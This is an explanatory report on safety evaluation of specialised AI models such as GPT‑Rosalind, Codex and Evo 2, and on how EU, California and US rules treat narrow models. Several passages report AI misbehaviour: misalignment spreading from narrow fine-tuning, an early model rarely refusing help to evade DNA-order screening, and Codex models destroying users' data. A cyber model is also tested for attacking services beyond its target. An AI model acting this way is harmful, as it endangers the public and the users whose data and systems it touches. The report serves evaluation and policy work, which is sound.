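Askin and colleagues came closest to testing such a case. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with several subjects and tasks. Every question had two coherent answers, and the researchers arbitrarily labelled one of them "misaligned". When they trained the model to give that answer for one combination of subject and task, it also gave misaligned answers for other combinations. This behaviour spread further when the training used a task the model had already learned well.

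A changed habit can therefore spread without any human stories in the training data. But this model had already learned every subject and task in its small world, so it was still general within that world. A fairer test would pre-train one model on a single subject and another on many, give both the same harmful fine-tuning, and compare how far the harm spreads within the subject they share.

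## How are specialised models tested, and when do the rules require it?

A developer that specialises a model it has already tested can repeat every safety test on the new version, or repeat only the tests that the extra training might affect and carry over the other results from the base model. The second option saves a lot of work, because a thorough biology or cyber evaluation needs experts to write questions and build test environments. But the developer has to guess correctly what the extra training changed, and narrow training can alter behaviour far outside its subject, as in emergent misalignment.

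In June 2026, OpenAI reused some of GPT‑5.5's test results for GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5, the life-science model it made by training GPT‑5.5 further. Current rules barely specify which tests a model adapted this way needs, and they don't cover some narrow models at all.

### How OpenAI assessed GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on abilities that could cause severe harm, covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. In each area, a model can reach a "High" level and then a "Critical" one. OpenAI reran its biology tests on GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5. It judged the model to be no better than GPT‑5.5 at cybersecurity, but didn't publish scores. For self-improvement, it relied on its earlier finding that GPT‑5.5 hadn't reached High, because the new training data was about biology and unrelated to AI research.

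The table gives the biology results. GPT‑5.5 Pro is a version of the base model that uses about ten times as much computing per answer.

| Biology test | GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 | GPT‑5.5 | GPT‑5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Specialist knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Troubleshooting published lab procedures | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
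| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Picking out the protein that binds to a target | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA better than a free tool does | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |

The model gained most at troubleshooting unpublished procedures. Scientists with PhDs wrote up 52 procedures they had used in the lab and set three questions on each, introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. The gain of nine percentage points is about 14 more correct answers out of 156. Novices lack this kind of hands-on knowledge, so the gain matters for misuse as well as research. However, GPT‑5.5 was already strong on this test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4% on it, a figure OpenAI uses as a warning level.

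OpenAI's figures show three scores on which the specialised model fell below its base, although OpenAI wrote that this happened only in virology. The other two drops are tiny, at about one question in 108 and a single DNA design in 550. The virology drop is larger, and OpenAI says it gave the model no specific training in that subject.

In the protein-binding test, a large relative gain means very little. OpenAI gave the models five similar proteins designed to attach to the same target, only one of which did. AlphaFold 2 had rated all five as likely to bind, so answering correctly required knowledge that the specialised tool lacked. The score rose almost eightfold, but OpenAI set its level of concern at 50%. It reasons that lab work takes many steps and errors compound, so a model that usually fails at one step can't speed up a project much. OpenAI didn't tell the models how many of the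 five would bind. If a correct answer means labelling all five correctly, tossing a coin for each protein would succeed once in 32 tries on average, and about 12% of the time at least once in the four tries the models had per question. On that reading, neither model showed any skill at the task.

After the new tests, OpenAI rated GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 High for biology but below Critical, the same overall rating GPT‑5.5 already had. It did change the safeguards considerably.

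### Vetting in place of blocking

OpenAI trained GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. Unlike OpenAI's widely available models, GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 has no automatic monitors that can block a dangerous answer in real time.

The main protection is control over who uses the model. An organisation has to show OpenAI that it does legitimate life-science work, has a credible use for the model and can govern that use safely. Approved customers must limit access to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders. Automated classifiers still look for suspicious activity, and OpenAI can investigate, restrict an account or close it, but the user may already have the answer by then.

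This suits a drug company whose chemists would otherwise lose time to refusals. It protects less against a dishonest employee or a stolen password. The number of possible users has also grown since April 2026, when only business customers in the United States could apply. In September, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a separate route for US and allied government bodies, and sponsored access for companies such as Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. In October, OpenAI added a plan for university laboratories, described in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

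The biology scores don't measure whether the vetting works. An outside evaluator could test the vetting by applying for access under a false identity. With a customer's cooperation, the evaluator could also send suspicious requests from an approved account and measure how long OpenAI takes to notice.

### When does a result carry over?

The simplest case is GPT‑Rosalind‑6, released in October 2026, because it has the same parameters as the general-purpose GPT‑6 Astra. It can do whatever Astra can, so OpenAI gave it the same Critical rating for cybersecurity. Its refusals differ from Astra's because OpenAI deliberately changed them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has separate sections on cybersecurity and self-improvement. Its biology section keeps four of the six tests from June and replaces the other two with four new ones, including one on how coronaviruses enter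 cells.

Refusals can also distort a test of knowledge. Infobae reported that GPT‑6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions about biological weapons and GPT‑Rosalind‑6 refused 9.4%. Counting only correct answers, Astra scored 63.3% and Rosalind 78.3%. The two models have identical parameters, so this gap does not mean that Rosalind knows much more biology. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer. This adjustment raised Rosalind's score from just below the 80% that indicates High capability to 85.0%.

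Safeguards need new tests even when the underlying model stays the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared several versions of one model, including one without OpenAI's external filters and one without any biological safeguards. Without the filters, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading DNA-order screening, which earlier models had usually refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness.

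After a model is trained further, it is harder to justify relying on earlier tests of its abilities. OpenAI's reasoning on self-improvement is plausible, since learning about proteins shouldn't make a model much better at designing neural networks. But OpenAI also wanted GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 to be good at genomics, which involves planning a long analysis, checking the data and building statistical models, and AI researchers need those skills too. The model improved very little at genomics, so it may have gained little that would transfer to AI research, but a direct test would settle the question better than an argument based on the subjects it was trained on.

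How close the base model is to the level of concern also matters. A developer can reasonably carry a result over if

base model's score + largest plausible rise < level of concern

A short test can estimate the middle term. Suppose the base model and the specialised one each attempt a separate random set of 100 cyber tasks, and each solves 50. Their scores are equal, but chance could hide a real difference. The standard error of the difference is

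√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 7.1 points

Multiplying by 1.645 gives a 95% upper limit of about 11.6 points. If the level of concern is 80%, the developer can stop there. If it is 60%, the equal scores aren't reassuring enough.

Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because only the tasks on which their results differ add uncertainty. If the results differ on 20 of the 100 tasks, ten in each direction, the upper limit falls to √(0.2/100) × 1.645, or about 7.4 points. At the same rate of difference, about 220 tasks would be enough to rule out a rise of more than five points.

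Models being compared also have to be tested under the same conditions. According to Infobae, OpenAI corrected one of GPT‑6 Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had been able to search the web during the test and the models it was compared with had not. A specialised model may come with extra databases and software, so an evaluator should test it with the tools its customers will use.

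Testing a model's abilities also doesn't measure how it behaves. GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 had the same general safety training as GPT‑5.5, but later training can weaken what a model learned earlier. A sensible minimum would be a small sample of tests for refusals, deception and unauthorised actions in fields unrelated to the new training. If the sample shows a change, the developer can run the full set.

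Developers may soon find inherited ratings less convenient. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT‑6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to reach High for self-improvement. GPT‑6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not reach that level. A biology version of Astra would start with Astra's High rating, and its developer would need evidence to lower it.

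### What did testing the coding models reveal?

OpenAI's Codex models show why evaluators should also test a specialised model outside its specialism. Before releasing GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a tool for programmers, in February 2026, OpenAI tested it on biology as well as cybersecurity. On 350 questions about virology experiments, the previous coding model, GPT‑5.2‑Codex, did better than every other model OpenAI compared, including the general-purpose ones. Refusals don't explain the result, because every model refused less than 4% of that test.

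On the questions about biological weapons, GPT‑5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model, refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT‑5.2‑Codex, a coding model. The coding training may have made GPT‑5.2‑Codex less likely to refuse, or OpenAI may have given the two models different safety training. Either way, the general-purpose model's refusal rate would have been a very poor estimate of the coding model's.

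In cybersecurity, the skills a model specialises in can also create the risk, so the case for new tests is even stronger. OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT‑5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The newer model differed in more than its coding training, so specialisation may not explain the whole rise, but an evaluator who reused GPT‑5's result three months later would have greatly underestimated the newer model's ability.

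OpenAI rated both GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max and GPT‑5.2‑Codex High for biology but below High for cybersecurity and self-improvement. GPT‑5.3‑Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, which cover separate challenges, flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. It only matched its predecessor on the first test, and it scored 90% against 87% on the second, a difference of about one challenge in 34. OpenAI says these tests can't prove High capability, partly because the simulated networks have no defenders, but it rated the model High for cybersecurity as a precaution.

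A month later, OpenAI extended the same safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI had built the coding skills of the Codex series into that model, so the specialised model was an early warning for the general one.

Specialised models may also need tests that nobody ran on the base model. OpenAI noticed that Codex models were prone to destroying data when a user edited files they were working on, a mistake that a chatbot without file access can't make. During reinforcement learning, it added a simulated user who made conflicting changes and rewarded GPT‑5.3‑Codex for leaving those changes alone. It also wrote a new test to check that this had worked.

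OpenAI later trained GPT‑6 Cyber, a version of GPT‑6 Astra, to find and exploit software flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it beat Astra on most cyber tasks, including tasks that Astra had attempted without refusing, so fewer refusals alone don't explain its better results. OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack a tempting service outside its assigned target. It held back in 99.93% of tests, and in every test where its instructions included safety rules. It has the same Critical rating as Astra, and only selected, approved customers can use it.

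Evo 2's developers trained it from scratch on DNA, so they had no base model whose test results they could carry over. The model also can't answer or refuse a troubleshooting question, so most of OpenAI's biology tests don't apply to it. Its developers left the genomes of certain viruses out of the training data and then checked that the model's predictions about those viruses were worse as a result. A fuller assessment would repeat that check after retraining that takes little compute, because anyone can download and modify the model. It would also test Evo 2 with a coding agent, since the two together may be able to do things that neither can do alone.

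### Where do the rules draw the line?

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate text or speech or make images or video from text. A model that meets these criteria can still be too narrow to count, for example if it only transcribes speech, and an unusually general model can count without meeting them.

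Developers of general-purpose models must document the models and how they tested them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, try to provoke dangerous behaviour and reduce serious risks. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

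Under the guidelines, a model that its own developer trains further still counts as the same model. On that basis GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 is a continuation of GPT‑5.5, so OpenAI would update its existing risk assessment instead of starting a new one. If another company does the further training and uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, that company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model. Cursor would meet this threshold with Composer 2 if the company's figures are right, because the open base model accounted for a quarter of the total compute and Cursor's own training used three times as much as the original.

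Most fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original model's training compute, but even a small amount can greatly change a model's safety. Maiwald and colleagues restored the viral knowledge missing from their largest protein model with at most 0.4% of its original training compute. The one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide who must do the paperwork, but not which safety tests to repeat.

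The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, comes closer to setting a rule for applying one model's test results to another. A company that has signed it can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has fully assessed if it foresees no materially different danger, finds no meaningful rise in scores on quick benchmarks, and knows of no change in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. It can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. OpenAI's conclusion about GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5's cyber ability follows similar reasoning. The model wouldn't qualify as easily for biological risk, because some biology scores rose and OpenAI removed the real-time blocking.

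California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new covered model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law sets no compute threshold for a substantial modification, so whether GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 needed its own report would depend on how a court read that phrase, and on GPT‑5.5's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

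President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a month before Evo 2's release.

Whether the rules cover Evo 2 depends on the definition they use. The table compares each threshold with the training compute of Evo 2's larger version, which is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6 × N × T rule.

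| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Evo 2's compute as a multiple of it | Further condition | Covers Evo 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | In force | 10²³ | 22 | Generates language, or images or video from text | Normally no |
| EU, systemic risk | In force | 10²⁵ | 0.22 | Is general-purpose | No |
| California, SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | 0.02 | Broad data and general output | No |
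| US order, biological data | Revoked | 10²³ | 22 | Mainly biological sequences | Would have |

The estimate is rough, but Evo 2 would exceed both 10²³ thresholds unless the estimate were more than 20 times too high. Evo 2 easily meets the compute criterion in the EU's test but fails the test overall because it generates DNA. A language model with the same training compute would normally be covered.

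### Should narrow models be exempt?

Universities make most biology models, and few of them have a legal department or a team of safety testers. If one expert needed a month to fully assess each model, the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey would take about 100 years of work, much of it on tools that predict ordinary proteins or design medicines. Many tests written for language models would also be pointless, since a protein model can't deceive a user or plan an attack. A narrow model's purpose is often clear enough for other rules to cover it. For example, a program that diagnoses cancer has to satisfy medical-device law whether or not it counts as general-purpose.

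But an exemption leaves some of the most capable tools outside the rules, since about one in seven of the strongest tools in the *Global Risk Index* was both risky and fully open. Voluntary testing doesn't make up for this, because few developers of biology models document a risk assessment. An exemption was also easier to defend when only experts could run these tools, but general-purpose assistants can now run many of them.

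The EU's output test also looks increasingly arbitrary. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design proteins using only reasoning and code. In computer tests, the latest ones matched or beat specialised models on most tasks, although they were clearly worse at predicting a complete protein structure. Specialised models also helped supply sequences and choose candidates for the laboratory tests. A protein sequence is a string of letters, so a GPT‑6 model that writes one as text can fall under the EU's rules while a specialised protein model that produces the same string falls outside them.

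Restoring the lower US threshold would only partly solve the problem. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 might cost as little as $50,000 today. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 25,000 chip-hours. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training would use about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. A version of GPT‑Rosalind would probably not be covered either, despite using far more compute, because most of its training data was used to train its general-purpose base model and isn't biological sequences.

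A better rule would base testing requirements on both the kind of data a model was trained on and what the model can do. Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving a family of viruses out of the training data mostly made models worse at tasks involving that family, so the training data is a useful first sign of risk. Developers could declare whether they had used sensitive data, and a short test could then show which models need a full assessment. The rule would depend on honest declarations, and regulators would have to keep the list of sensitive data up to date. But a laboratory that models plant enzymes would have almost nothing to do, while one that trains on viruses that infect people would have to test its model before releasing it.
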